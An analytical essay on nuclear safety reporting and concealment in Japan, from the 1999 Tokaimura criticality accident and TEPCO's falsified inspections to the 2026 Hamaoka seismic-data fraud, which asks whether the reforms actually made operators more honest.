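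The next day the leader asked a planning officer, who held the national qualification for supervising nuclear fuel. The officer thought about it for an hour, considering only whether residue in the tank might spoil the product, then phoned to agree. The officer also warned the leader not to open the ammonia valve, mistakenly believing that only a solid precipitate was dangerous. The crew poured in four batches that afternoon. The chain reaction began at about 10:35 on 30 September, as they were adding the seventh batch, which brought the total to about 16.6 kg, almost seven times the limit.

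The chain reaction continued for about twenty hours, until JCO employees had drained the water from the tank's jacket. Hisashi Ouchi, who received the largest dose, at least four times the level that kills about half of those exposed, died on 21 December. Masato Shinohara died on 27 April 2000. The crew leader survived. The authorities evacuated 161 people from the surrounding 350 metres and advised some 310,000 to stay indoors. Estimates of the number exposed vary. A US Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff report, *NRC Review of the Tokai-mura Criticality Accident* (2000), gives an early Japanese figure of 436. Kobayashi and Tamura's *Accident caused due to a critical phenomenon of nuclear fission* lists 664 injured, which must be a count of people exposed, since most of the doses were small.

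JCO's report of the accident was slow but, on the main point, apparently honest. It reached the STA at 11:19. The Nuclear Safety Commission's *A Summary of the Report of the Criticality Accident Investigation Committee* (1999) criticised the delay and JCO's failure to tell the fire station that this was a nuclear accident. Three firefighters who carried the injured workers received measurable doses. But the village of Tokaimura later said that JCO's first message had raised the possibility of a chain reaction. Few people believed it. Kanamori, then a safety manager at PNC's successor, recalls in *JCO Criticality Accident Termination Operation* (2010) that most of the experts assembled there that afternoon thought a chemical explosion more likely. Chain reactions were supposed to be almost impossible at such plants.

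### Why no accident report could have given warning

JCO had no accident to report until 10:35 that morning. It had made 963 kg of uranium products for Joyo in the small building between March 1993 and June 1998, according to *U.S. DOE Trip Report of Visit to Tokyo and Toki-mura, Japan* (Richardson, 2000), which gives the findings of three specialists sent by the US energy secretary. Nobody was hurt during those runs, and each one would have reassured the staff that the method worked. A duty to report near misses might not have helped much either, because the storage column's shape kept the extra batches from coming close to a chain reaction. Only a duty to disclose changes in working methods could have revealed this practice.

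JCO did have a duty of that kind, since it needed the prime minister's permission to change its equipment or methods. STA officials told the American visitors that the licence also required JCO to have a safety committee check every change, and to submit to the agency any that went beyond the licence. In October 1999 the visitors found no record that the committee had looked at the new procedure. The court later established that it had done so on 8 September 1995, and that the officer JCO had appointed under the reactor law to supervise the handling of nuclear fuel was present. The committee agreed to carry on, and JCO submitted nothing. The requirement to disclose changes depended on the same operator's willingness to speak up, and a failure to disclose was even less likely to be exposed because a change in procedure doesn't set off alarms.

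The STA also took JCO's lack of reportable events as a sign of safety. After the 1997 explosion at PNC's plant, it considered inspecting JCO but decided not to for this reason. By then, JCO workers had been using the buckets for four years. NRC staff called the decision not to inspect a missed opportunity. A regulator that uses accident reports to decide where to inspect will tend to skip both the safest plants and dangerous plants where no one has been hurt yet, and it has no way to tell them apart.

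Inspections were sparse. STA officials told the American visitors that they had inspected JCO's plants seven times since licensing, most recently in 1992. Monthly patrols began in 1998, and inspectors visited the small building on two of them, but it was idle both times. The World Nuclear Association's statement that the regulator came twice a year is probably based on these two visits. The Labour Ministry inspected once a year and had found the building closed in each of the last two years. The IAEA's team concluded that the law did not seem to require periodic inspection of such a plant.

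Inspectors may have found the building empty by chance. It ran for about two months a year, so four visits on random days would have had roughly a 50% chance of all finding it idle. An inspector who checks a plant like this without first asking for its production schedule is likely to see clean, unused equipment. STA staff did inspect part of the building in March 1995, two years after the buckets came into use, but they checked only an alteration to the product store.

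Even this light inspection may have encouraged the crew to use a more dangerous vessel. Satoshi Fujino of CNIC, who read the trial records for Nuke Info Tokyo's *JCO Criticality Accident*, reports that the surviving worker gave the patrols as one reason for using the precipitation tank, which did not have a safe shape. The storage column did, but it needed an illegal temporary pipe that the crew would have had to remove whenever an STA inspector came. The court's account of the decision on 28 September gives only practical reasons, such as the low valve, the liquid left behind in the pipes and the useful stirrer, so the patrols were probably a secondary motive.

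### The verdicts and the regulator's share of the blame

On 3 March 2003 the Mito court convicted JCO and six employees. It found all six employees guilty of professional negligence causing death and gave them suspended prison sentences of two to three years. The former head of the plant received the heaviest sentence, three years suspended for five years, and a fine of 500,000 yen. The crew leader, who had nearly died, received two years suspended for three. The court also convicted the plant head and two other managers of using the buckets without permission, from ten days after the safety committee's meeting until the accident. It fined JCO one million yen, a small sum compared with the compensation of at least $93 million that news reports had expected the company to pay. Neither side appealed. The STA had revoked JCO's licence long before the verdict.

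The defence argued that the regulator and PNC had contributed to the accident, but the trial did not settle how much they were to blame. In Nuke Info Tokyo's *Judgement on JCO Criticality Accident*, Fujino writes that the court agreed with the prosecution not to extend legal responsibility beyond JCO, but gave lighter sentences than the prosecution wanted because the defendants were not the only cause. Fujino objected that the court should then have named the other causes. The court had not called the STA officials who supervised JCO, the commission members who had endorsed the licence or the people at PNC who ordered the solution.

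There is good evidence against the STA. According to the trial records that Fujino read, the official who reviewed JCO's application in 1984 was on a two-year secondment from PNC, JCO's customer, and returned there immediately after approving it. Fujino suspects that PNC sent the reviewer to get the application approved, which is consistent with the dates but not proven by them. The application said that JCO would make a solution but not how, and the review dealt only with powder. The court agreed that the licence had not clearly defined the process for making solution, and the Nuclear Safety Commission acknowledged that the review of this step had been inadequate. The review had also concluded that a chain reaction was impossible, so the STA did not require an alarm designed to detect one.

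NRC staff put inadequate regulatory oversight first among the three root causes, ahead of JCO's safety culture and training. They were also explaining why such an accident was unlikely in the United States, and the contrast made their own inspections look good. They still accepted that the approved process would have been safe.

Fujino goes further and argues that the STA forced JCO's workers into irregular methods by licensing equipment meant for powder. This is harder to accept because JCO first broke the one-batch rule in 1985 while making powder, a year before PNC ordered any solution. The vague licence also doesn't explain Ogawa's admission that JCO had expected a refusal. The STA's failures made it easy to keep up the concealment for fourteen years, but JCO's managers chose to conceal, and the court had reason to convict them.

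The Nuclear Safety Commission had foreseen a problem with holding individuals to account. Its interim report of November 1999 had already led to changes in the law. The final report, a month later, ended with a list of conflicts its members had met while looking for remedies, including "if responsibilities are too strict, cover-ups result". The commission thought the future of nuclear energy depended on resolving such conflicts, but it left them for later work.

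## Did later reforms stop the concealment?

Japan tightened its nuclear rules after each scandal, and each time more concealment later came to light. Some of the hidden events predated the reforms, which could not have prevented them. Since 2003, Japanese operators seem to have reported accidents faster and more fully, but several have continued to neglect or alter safety data. This is the evidence an operator supplies to show that its plant is safe, such as inspection records, descriptions of rock samples and earthquake calculations. The largest recent case became public in January 2026.

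| Date | Reform | Next known test |
|---|---|---|
| October 1998 | The government turned PNC into a smaller body with a new name | Monju's leak alarm, March 2008 |
| December 1999 | Laws on emergency notification, inspections and protection for informants | A letter about TEPCO, July 2000 |
| 2002–2003 | Compulsory inspection records, heavier penalties and a rule on tolerable cracks | Unchecked parts at Shimane, 2010 |
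| May 2007 | A 30-point plan after a review of past records | Shimane, then Fukushima in 2011 |
| September 2012 | An independent Nuclear Regulation Authority | Monju's missed inspections, November 2012 |

### A new name for PNC and two new laws

On 1 October 1998 PNC became the Japan Nuclear Cycle Development Institute. It gave up prospecting for uranium abroad, enrichment research and the type of reactor it had developed at Fugen, and moved its headquarters from Tokyo to Tokaimura. It kept Monju, the reprocessing plant, most of its staff and its supervisor, the STA. The reform made the organisation smaller without changing who checked its reports. A merger in 2005 created its successor, JAEA. When Monju's sodium alarm sounded in March 2008, JAEA was again late in reporting it.

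Parliament went further after the JCO accident. ATOMICA (2001), a Japanese nuclear encyclopaedia, records that the upper house passed two laws on 13 December 1999, less than eleven weeks after the chain reaction began. The Act on Special Measures Concerning Nuclear Emergency Preparedness obliges an operator to notify the state, the prefecture and the municipality at once when certain measurable events occur, such as radiation at the site boundary passing a set level, which leaves staff less to interpret. The amended reactor law brought fuel plants such as JCO's under regular inspection and placed government safety inspectors near nuclear sites. It also allowed workers to report violations to the minister and forbade employers to punish them for it.

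Four days before the vote, 35 companies and research bodies, led by the power companies, launched a Nuclear Safety Network to spread good safety habits through the industry. One power company, Hokuriku Electric, had its own accidental chain reaction that June and told no one outside the company until 2007.

### The letter about TEPCO

The first known test of the protection for informants came within seven months. On 3 July 2000 MITI, which still supervised commercial reactors, received a letter from someone who had worked on inspections for General Electric (GE), the American company that checked reactors for Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO). According to a November 2002 report to the Atomic Energy Commission's citizens' panel, the writer reported that inspectors had found six cracks in a steam dryer at Fukushima Daiichi's unit 1 in 1989, serious enough to call for a replacement, and that the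 writer had been required to sign a report that left them out.

MITI telephoned TEPCO the next day and asked it to check, according to TEPCO's *Outline of Related Events*. TEPCO answered that it could not confirm the problem, and a ministry inspection in September found nothing either. A second letter, in November, alleged that GE had dismissed an engineer over a wrench left inside a reactor in 1994. MITI asked TEPCO to look into this at unit 1, but the incident had happened at unit 3, which GE did not confirm until May 2002.

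The ministry then told TEPCO who the informant was. The Japan Times' *Agency named Tepco informant* (2002) reported that on 25 December 2000 officials sent the company papers bearing the informant's signature, along with records of the informant's conversations with the ministry. The newspaper called this a leak and a violation of government policy. According to the panel's report, the informant had wanted anonymity in August but by 13 November had agreed that the ministry could reveal the name to those concerned, so officials had some permission. A review committee under the minister still judged it "extremely inappropriate" to have given TEPCO private details and the name, which the inquiry did not need.

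It was also unclear whether the new law covered the informant. CNIC's *Govt Agency Proposes "Defects Standards" and Citizens Against the Plan* reports that only a company's own employees could use the complaint procedure, and that TEPCO and the regulator argued over whether a contractor's worker qualified. The inquiry went ahead after the regulator decided that contract workers qualified. By then the informant had already lost the job for another reason, so the ban on dismissal could no longer help.

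The case was not made public for almost twenty-six months. In January 2001 it passed from MITI to the new Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), part of the ministry that succeeded MITI. For over a year officials questioned TEPCO, which passed some of their questions on to GE. NISA decided to approach GE directly only in October 2001. This was productive because GE had kept inspection documents that TEPCO had destroyed after a year, according to Modern Power Systems' *More utilities drawn into inspection scandal*. In March 2002 GE told NISA that other reports might also be false. NISA said the delay occurred because it had needed time to protect the informant and had not known whether it had the right to investigate, as quoted in CNIC's *Revelation of Endless N-damage Cover-ups*. The first reason is hard to reconcile with how the ministry had handled the informant's name.

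On 29 August 2002, NISA and TEPCO announced 29 suspect cases from the late 1980s and the 1990s. NISA later found possible breaches of technical standards or record-keeping duties in six, missing or untrue reports to the government in five, poor practice in another five and nothing wrong in 13. In one case, TEPCO found that the English version of an inspection report included signs of cracks that were missing from the Japanese version. TEPCO's chairman, president, nuclear vice-president and two advisers resigned.

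Two months later TEPCO admitted to a more serious deception, the rigging of official tests of unit 1 in 1991 and 1992. Staff had pumped compressed air into the containment vessel, which is meant to hold in radioactivity, so that it would seem to leak less than it did. The electricity law's three-year time limit for prosecution had passed, but the government prepared to order the reactor shut for a year. TEPCO eventually had to stop all 17 of its reactors.

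The 1999 law helped somewhat, since officials handled the complaint under its new procedure. But the procedure worked mainly because the informant persisted and a foreign contractor had kept its files.

### The changes after 2002

TEPCO's internal inquiry found that maintenance staff cared most about finishing inspections on schedule and had come to believe that they need not report a fault if it did not endanger safety. The reforms addressed both this belief and outright lying. Operators had inspected much of their equipment voluntarily, without clear legal rules. The government made those inspections and their records compulsory, raised the penalties for organisations that cheat, and planned an outside committee to monitor how NISA handled informants. CNIC objected that operators had to keep the new records but did not have to submit them.

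Another reform set Japan's first official standard for how large a crack an operator could leave in service. Toshiaki Enomoto, a former TEPCO vice-president, blamed the earlier lack of a standard on public hostility to nuclear power. The new standard let a reactor run with cracks that an engineering assessment showed to be tolerable. CNIC campaigned against it, warning that a core shroud, the steel cylinder around the fuel, could stay in use with a crack along half its circumference. Fukushima's prefectural assembly also voted to oppose it. The opponents had reason to worry about safety margins, but the laxer rule on repairs probably led staff to record cracks more honestly, because they have a strong reason to write "no cracks" when the rules treat every harmless crack as a scandal.

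The new inspection system started in October 2003. The next large disclosures, in 2007, were nearly all about earlier events, so they are better evidence of how well the 1999 and 2002 efforts uncovered past events than of how well the 2003 rules worked.

### Shika-1 and the review of 2006

In November 2006 NISA ordered the power companies to search their records for past misconduct. World Nuclear News' *Shika 1 criticality rated at INES 2* (2007) traces the order to mishandled data from hydroelectric dams and building work that violated the River Law, not to problems at reactors.

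On 15 March 2007 Hokuriku Electric admitted that its Shika-1 reactor had an uncontrolled chain reaction that lasted fifteen minutes on 18 June 1999. Staff were preparing a test during a routine inspection, with the lids off both the reactor vessel and the containment, when a valve error let three of the 89 control rods slip out of position. According to White's *Shika-1 Uncontrolled Criticality Incident Cover-up*, the plant manager decided not to tell the government and the plant kept no records of the incident. NISA ordered the reactor shut on the day of the admission. The event was later rated level 2 on the international scale, one level above Monju's sodium leak.

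Hokuriku stayed silent through the JCO accident three months later, when the country was discussing accidental chain reactions. It was still silent after the law protecting informants passed, and when NISA ordered a general check of operators' inspection records in 2002. There is no sign that anyone at the plant used the reporting channel parliament had created.

Reporting the Shika accident might have helped other plants, and an earlier report from Fukushima Daiichi might have helped Shika. On 22 March 2007 TEPCO disclosed that five of 137 control rods had slipped out at that plant's unit 3 during an inspection in November 1978. According to Japan Press Weekly's *7 1/2 hour-long N-plant criticality accident concealed for nearly 30 years* (2007), the core had probably sustained a chain reaction for seven and a half hours. The Atomic Energy Commission's *On Ensuring Transparency and the Public's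 Confidence in the Safety Assurance* (2007) treats failure to report such accidents as a refusal to take part in the system through which operators worldwide learn from each other's mistakes.

The review also turned up hidden emergency shutdowns. The Japan Times Weekly's *Reactor emergency covered up* (2007) reported that TEPCO had admitted to a 1985 shutdown in Fukushima and a 1992 shutdown in Niigata. Tohoku Electric admitted to a 1998 shutdown at Onagawa-1. World Nuclear News' *Tohoku admits secret shutdown* (2007) reported that staff had not even told company officials about it and that the time limit for legal action had passed.

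The total number of irregularities is hard to establish. CNIC's *Nuclear State and Industry* counts 10,646 in the reports that twelve companies filed on 30 March 2007, of which 455 concerned nuclear plants. TEPCO had 230 of these and Chubu Electric 123. Japan Press Weekly's *Electric power companies report 97 of irregularity cases at N-plant operations* (2007) gives 97 for the same filings. The two nuclear figures may both be right, since one kind of falsification may recur over many years and be counted either once or each time. In January 2007 TEPCO reported that it had falsified data from official nuclear inspections nearly 200 times, according to Dawn's *Japan firm admits it falsified data at N-plants*, and its follow-up report that March grouped these into seven cases at 13 reactors. The totals also mix serious irregularities with trivial ones. Kansai Electric's summary lists eight nuclear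 cases, of which four broke only the company's internal rules, three had only a slight bearing on the law or local agreements, and one was a breach that involved repairs.

The review uncovered far more than the general check of 2002, and TEPCO had to include a separate volume explaining why its 2002 check had missed the falsified inspection data. One reason the review found more may be that confessing had become less risky, since three-year time limits had run out on many of the offences. On 20 April 2007 NISA announced measures against only four companies, over seven reactors. It required them to change their safety rules but did not suspend any licences. CNIC thought such leniency would invite more misconduct. It may also have made companies more willing to report, although Hokuriku's reactor did have to shut, and no company could have been sure of lenient treatment before it reported.

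Even this review was incomplete. On 6 April, a week after the companies had filed, the manufacturer Hitachi disclosed that in 1988 TEPCO had asked it to put a faulty part's serial number on a replacement to avoid a government inspection. As in 2002, the information came from a contractor. A week later NISA admitted to campaigners that it could not be sure everything had been found.

NISA responded with a 30-item action plan dated 7 May 2007. The plan was meant to settle past misconduct, make new misconduct harder, spread the lessons of accidents and change the character of the companies.

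### Accident reports since 2003

NISA also argued that the reforms had already worked. In April 2007 it told the Atomic Energy Commission that inspections were effective because nobody had reported any unlawful falsification since the new system began in October 2003, according to the commission's *Toward Recovery of the Public's Confidence in Efforts to Assure the Safety* (2007). The commission accepted the resulting measures as appropriate. The absence of reports was weak evidence on its own. The STA had reasoned in much the same way when it decided not to inspect JCO, and the new system had run for only three and a half years, while the Shika-1 accident stayed hidden for almost eight.

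Other evidence supports the claim better. TEPCO's nearly 200 falsifications began in 1977 and ended in 2002. *Reflections on the TEPCO Trial* (2020), an essay on the prosecution of TEPCO executives over Fukushima, places more than 200 false reports in the years before the 2011 disaster, which could suggest that they continued until then. From 2003 the industry also ran a public database, NUCIA, where power companies entered faults too minor for the law to require reporting, so one plant could learn about another's stuck valve before it led to an accident. A rise in published faults after 2003 would not by itself prove greater honesty, because a new place to publish raises the count. But companies that had hidden chain reactions were now publishing minor defects, and the informal reluctance to report anything "not dangerous" had weakened somewhat.

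The hardest test of the reforms came on 11 March 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the power at Fukushima Daiichi. Despite the chaos at the plant, TEPCO sent its first notice under the 1999 emergency law at 15:42, within minutes of losing power at the first reactors. The law had replaced an awkward judgement about whether to report with a short list of conditions, including the loss of all alternating-current power.

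TEPCO was much less open about how bad the accident was. For two months it described three melted reactor cores as "core damage". South China Morning Post's *Ex-utility chief blamed for delayed mention of 'meltdown' in Fukushima incident* reported the June 2016 findings of three lawyers commissioned by TEPCO. They concluded that the company's president at the time, Masataka Shimizu, had told staff to avoid the word "meltdown" although he knew the extent of the damage. Earlier that year TEPCO had admitted that its own manual defined a meltdown as damage to more than 5% of the core. It had estimated damage at that level within days of the tsunami. The lawyers inferred that Shimizu believed the prime minister's office wanted the word avoided, but they had not interviewed anyone from that office, and politicians who had served there denied it.

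This was concealment by understatement, as when PNC called Monju's leak minor. The authorities knew more than the public because TEPCO had sent them its damage estimates. Rules on when an operator must notify the authorities do not govern the words its president allows at a press conference. In February 2015 TEPCO also admitted that it had known for months that contaminated rainwater from the ruined plant was draining into the sea.

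These failures were serious, as was Monju's late call in 2008. None of them resembles Shika-1, where the plant kept the event out of its records for years, but a well-hidden accident from this period could still emerge.

### Unchecked equipment at Shimane and Monju

The record on safety data is worse, and the problems began before the new regulator existed. In 2010 Chugoku Electric disclosed that it had not checked 123 components at its Shimane plant, some since 1988. The Japan Times' *Safety failures at nuclear plant* (2010) reported that 57 were in the government's most important category and that one belonged to an emergency cooling system. Chugoku was among the four companies that NISA had sanctioned in 2007. The lapse may have been neglect rather than deceit, but compulsory records are meant to expose neglect too, and for over six years they had not exposed this lapse.

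After Fukushima, the government abolished both NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission and replaced them with the NRA in September 2012. Supervision moved from the ministry that promoted nuclear power to the environment ministry, which removed the conflict of interest that had affected the STA and NISA. *Reflections on the TEPCO Trial* was cautious about the effect, saying that "time will tell".

The NRA faced its first test, at the Monju reactor, within about two months of its creation. Monju had restarted in May 2010 but stopped that August, when a 3.3-tonne fuel-handling device fell into the reactor vessel. In November 2012 its operator, JAEA, told the NRA that it had let inspections lapse on nearly 10,000 pieces of equipment. In May 2013 the NRA ordered JAEA to stop preparing for a restart. Inspectors kept finding lapses, and in November 2015 the NRA recommended that the science minister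 look for another operator. The ministry found none able to take over, and on 21 December 2016 the government decided to close the reactor.

Monju had by then run for about 250 days. JAEA had privately estimated in 2012 that decommissioning would cost 300 billion yen. Ryall's *Monju* reported that the public learned of this only years later, when the Mainichi newspaper obtained the figure. Neither the 1998 reorganisation nor the 2005 merger had given the operator the habits the plant needed. But the NRA had been willing to stop a national project over inspection records when nobody had been hurt, which the STA had not done with JCO.

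### Rock samples at Tsuruga-2

Japan Atomic Power Company, another of the four companies sanctioned in 2007, wanted to restart its Tsuruga-2 reactor. The NRA's rules prohibit important buildings on faults that could move, so the company had to show that a fault near the reactor was inactive and did not run beneath it. Its evidence included written descriptions of rock drilled from boreholes.

In February 2020 NRA staff noticed that the company had changed some of these descriptions since earlier submissions. In places it had deleted its original observation that material in the rock was loose and replaced it with the opposite. The company said it had updated its notes after examining samples under a microscope and had not meant to mislead. That is possible, but whether the material is soft or hard is evidence about whether a fault has moved recently, and a reader of the new version could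 not tell that the company had once described it differently.

The NRA suspended the review, resumed it and suspended it again over further errors. On 13 November 2024 it formally refused permission because the company could not rule out an active fault beneath the reactor. This was its first refusal under the rules introduced after Fukushima. The altered notes delayed the company and damaged its credibility, but the NRA might have refused permission because of the geology even if every note had been accurate.

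In this case the regulator itself detected the problem, by comparing documents. It could do so only because it held both versions.

### Earthquake data at Hamaoka

Only Chubu Electric and its contractor held the evidence that would have exposed the problem at the company's Hamaoka plant. The plant stands on a stretch of coast where seismologists expect a very large earthquake, and its reactors have been shut since 2011. Chubu applied to the NRA for safety reviews of unit 4 in February 2014 and unit 3 in June 2015. Both reviews required it to calculate the strongest shaking the site might experience.

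Simulations of the same earthquake give somewhat different shaking each time because some inputs are random. Chubu told the NRA that for each scenario it generated 20 simulated waves at random and used the one closest to their average as the representative wave. According to *Origin and Motivation of Data Fabrication of Design Basis Seismic Ground Motion* (Kamisawa, 2026), which draws on Chubu's own report of 31 March, staff did not follow this procedure. From around 2012 they had new sets of 20 generated until one produced a representative wave they liked. After a review meeting in May 2018, at which the NRA asked for a harsher assumption about a nearby fault, they chose the wave they wanted first and then picked 19 others whose average was close to it.

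The second method makes the average meaningless, because almost any wave can look typical if someone chooses the other waves in the set. According to Adnkronos' *Chubu Electric Suspected of N-Plant Data Fraud Cover-Up* (2026), Chubu's contractor picked from more than 1,000 data points, and in some cases from nearly 30,000. A lower estimate of the shaking could reduce the cost of reinforcement and shorten the work. Kamisawa guesses that staff wanted to stay near the 1,200 gal of horizontal shaking that Chubu had already adopted, which is a little more than the acceleration of gravity.

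Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026) reported that an outside committee of lawyers, in conclusions published on 14 September, found improper practices in at least 208 of the 225 assessments under suspicion, including false explanations to the regulator. Senior managers had dismissed concerns that employees raised in 2019 and 2021, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026) reported that top management had made an early restart a key target and harshly reprimanded the permit team for slow progress. The committee found no direct link between the president or chairman and the manipulation, but pressure from top management can lead to manipulation without one.

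The NRA had missed all of this. In 2023 it broadly accepted Chubu's figures, and Kamisawa argues that it should at least have checked the data behind them. It learned of the fraud from an outside informant in February 2025 and asked Chubu for documents and an explanation. Nuclear Engineering International's *Hamaoka safety review suspended* reports that the company confirmed the misconduct that December, and Chubu told the public on 5 January 2026. Eleven months passed between the tip and the announcement, less than half the time the TEPCO letters had taken. None of these accounts suggests that the NRA gave the informant's name to the company. The Star's *Japan's nuclear watchdog starts probe of plant operator's HQ over data fraud* (2026) reports that inspectors entered Chubu's headquarters three weeks after the announcement.

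The NRA's secretariat reported in July that Chubu had continued the fraud even after the regulator's hearings began in May 2025, affecting 69 of the 225 data sets. Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Continued N-Plant Data Fraud during Probe* (2026) also quotes the finding that the company had kept almost no records of how it set the maximum shaking. Chubu had gone through the 2007 review, reported the second-highest number of nuclear irregularities and filed its plan to prevent more. By the committee's account, the earthquake fraud was under way about five years later.

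Chubu has faced heavy consequences, mostly in lost time. It is withdrawing both applications, after eleven years of review for one reactor and twelve for the other, and its president and chairman left at the end of September. On 26 November it submitted an improvement plan to the industry minister and announced action against seven former executives. *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026) reports that the company asked Satoru Katsuno, its president when the misconduct occurred, to voluntarily return half of six months' pay. A former head of nuclear civil engineering must return half of two years' salary. Chubu still plans to reapply for both reactors.

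## Can these cases be read as a natural experiment?

The Japanese cases do not meet the standard for a natural experiment, in which events rather than a researcher change one condition, and researchers compare the result with a case where it did not change. Japan kept a duty to report nuclear accidents for decades while parliament and the ministries changed most of the rules around it, but the record cannot reliably show which changes made operators honest. It can still disprove two common claims about reporting duties, and for the most serious accidents it allows a rough estimate of how often the duty failed.

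### What the test requires

In *Natural Experiments*, Titiunik (2021) found that researchers use the term "natural experiment" in three ways. Some reserve it for cases where someone other than the researcher assigned the treatment by lottery, some accept an outside event that sorts people almost at random, and some accept any comparison of a treated group with an untreated one. A clear example of the first kind comes from Texas, where state senators drew slips of paper after the 2002 election to decide whether their next term would last two years or four. Hard-working senators were no more likely than idle ones to draw a short term, so later differences between the two groups probably came from the length of the term.

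Titiunik's own definition requires an outside factor that gave every case some chance of ending up in either group, though not necessarily a lottery. For an unbiased comparison, the sorting must also be unrelated to how the cases would have turned out anyway. In Japan, this would require a change to one reporting rule that left some operators unaffected and was made for reasons unrelated to how honestly the operators had been reporting.

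### Japan's reforms against the test

Japan usually changed several rules at once. In April and May 2007 NISA ordered seven plants to rewrite their safety rules, planned extra inspections at nine reactors and appointed seven senior officials to supervise the plants. It also told resident inspectors to read alarm printouts daily and walk around sites without company escorts, and it proposed making it mandatory to report unplanned control-rod movements. By January 2009 it had introduced another inspection system, according to the Government of Japan's *National Report of Japan for the Fifth Review Meeting* (2010). If companies reported more faithfully in 2010, it would be impossible to tell which measure was responsible. The effect of creating the NRA in 2012 is no easier to isolate, because most reactors were idle and had fewer accidents to report or hide.

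The penalties also changed. In 2002 the government prepared to shut a TEPCO reactor for a year over the rigged airtightness tests. In 2007 it ordered no suspension over the part that TEPCO had slipped past inspectors in 1988, although Hitachi had been involved both times. CNIC asked why, and the conduct alone does not easily explain the difference.

Japan also had no obvious comparison group, because national law bound all the power companies at once. The nearest substitute is a comparison between TEPCO's own divisions. After 2002 the company and the government concentrated on its nuclear division, while its thermal and hydroelectric divisions received mainly a company-wide ethics programme. In March 2007 TEPCO sorted 22 cases of falsified inspection data by date. All eight nuclear cases dated from before the 2002 scandal. Three hydroelectric cases continued after it, and three new cases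 began in the thermal division.

This is some of the better evidence that the reforms reduced falsification, particularly as the eight nuclear cases covered nearly 200 occasions over 25 years. But TEPCO was counting its own offences, and the three-year time limit made it safer to confess to falsification that took place in 1995 than in 2005. The divisions also did different work, and TEPCO graded all six of the later cases as minor.

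The reforms were also not assigned at random, because NISA chose the seven plants for what they had hidden. A plant with a clean record could not have received the same treatment. Reforms that follow an unusually bad year also tend to look successful, because the next year is likely to be better even without them.

The review of 2006 and 2007 came closer to a natural experiment. Nuke Info Tokyo's *Not Again* describes how revelations about Chugoku Electric's dams led to revelations about wastewater from its Shimonoseki thermal plant, and then about nuclear plants owned by four other companies. Officials therefore began searching nuclear records for a reason that had little to do with nuclear accidents. But the search covered every power company, so there was none left for comparison, and it changed the chance of discovery without changing the duty to report.

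### Fifteen cases side by side

The table lists fifteen of the better-documented cases in the order the concealment began. The delay runs until the public learned of the matter.

| Case | Became public | Delay | Form | Route of exposure | Rules in force | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEPCO's inspection data, 1977–2002 | January 2007 | 4 to 30 years | Falsification | Review on NISA's order | 1957 law, then 1999 laws | Order to rewrite safety rules |
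| Fukushima Daiichi-3 chain reaction, 1978 | March 2007 | 28 years | Omission | Review on NISA's order | 1957 law | Order to rewrite safety rules |
| JCO's working methods, from 1985 | October 1999 | 14 years | Omission | The fatal accident | 1957 law | Loss of licence, convictions |
| Fukushima Daini-4 replacement part, 1988 | April 2007 | 18 years | Falsification | Contractor | 1957 law | Order to rewrite safety rules |
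| TEPCO's cracks, from 1989 | August 2002 | 13 years | Omission | Informant | 1957 law | Resignations |
| TEPCO's airtightness tests, 1991–92 | October 2002 | 10 to 11 years | Falsification | Inquiries after the informant's letters | 1957 law | Order to shut one reactor for a year |
| Monju leak, December 1995 | December 1995 to January 1996 | 3 days to 5 weeks | All four | Prefectural and STA officials | 1957 law | None recorded |
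| Waste plant fire, March 1997 | April 1997 | About a month | Delay, falsification | Official investigators | 1957 law | Prosecution |
| Fugen leak, April 1997 | April 1997 | 30 hours | Delay | PNC's late report | 1957 law | Suspension of PNC plants |
| Onagawa-1 shutdown, 1998 | 2007 | About 9 years | Omission | Review on NISA's order | 1957 law | None, time limit past |
| Shika-1 chain reaction, June 1999 | March 2007 | Nearly 8 years | Omission | Review on NISA's order | 1957 law | Reactor shutdown, order to rewrite safety rules |
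| Fukushima Daiichi meltdowns, March 2011 | May 2011 | 2 months | Understatement | TEPCO's late admission | 1999 laws | None known |
| Hamaoka earthquake data, from about 2012 | January 2026 | About 14 years | Falsification | Informant | NRA rules | Suspension of safety reviews |
| Fukushima Daiichi rainwater drain, 2014 | February 2015 | Months | Omission | TEPCO's late admission | NRA rules | None known |
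| Tsuruga-2 rock notes, by 2020 | 2020 | Unclear | Omission | NRA staff | NRA rules | Suspension of safety review |

The operator corrected the record without an outside push in only three of the fifteen cases, and all three corrections were late. Informants or contractors exposed four cases, officials who checked for themselves exposed three, and NISA's review exposed four. In the remaining case, JCO's methods came to light because the accident killed two workers. The true share of voluntary corrections may be even lower, because no operator has admitted to the cover-ups that remain undiscovered. But the cases may also leave out operators that quietly corrected a report within a week, since they rarely make the news.

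The informant in the Hamaoka case used a channel that parliament created after the JCO accident, so at least this part of the 1999 reforms eventually worked as its drafters intended. *Chubu Electric's Data Cherry-Picking Discovered via Whistleblowing*, on Nippon.com, reports that the tip reached the NRA through the reporting system under the reactor law.

Five cases became public within months, and all five involved a leak, a fire or a wrecked plant that outsiders had reason to look at. The other nine took more than four years, so even the shortest of those delays was longer than the three and a half clean years that NISA cited to the Atomic Energy Commission as proof that its inspections worked.

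The same delays undermine a comparison of old cases with new ones. Eleven of the fifteen concealments began before the 1999 laws and four after them, but the older ones have had longer to surface, so the lower count may not mean progress. A fraud that began in 2020 and stayed hidden as long as Hamaoka's would come out in 2034.

The fifteen rows also contain fewer than fifteen independent pieces of evidence. Seven concern TEPCO, the company that investigators searched hardest. Some admissions encouraged others. World Nuclear News reported that Chubu and Tohoku disclosed similar incidents after Hokuriku disclosed the one at Shika-1.

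### The cover-ups nobody found

The number of exposed cover-ups is the number that occur multiplied by the share that investigators find, and outsiders see only the product. Suppose a country has 100 reportable events every year, and a reform makes operators more honest and gives investigators better tools. The second and third rows below show two possible futures for that country. All the numbers are invented.

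| | Reported truthfully | Hidden | Share of hidden events found | Exposed cover-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reform | 60 | 40 | 10% | 4 |
| After the reform | 80 | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| After a slide into neglect | 40 | 60 | 5% | 3 |

The reform halves concealment, yet newspapers report two and a half times as many scandals. Under neglect, they report fewer, although operators now hide more than half of all events. An audit of old records distorts the count further. If the old regime left 36 undiscovered events a year, 180 would remain after five years, and an audit that found a third of them would add 60 old scandals to the 10 new ones. Japan's 2007 disclosures also came largely from reviews of old records.

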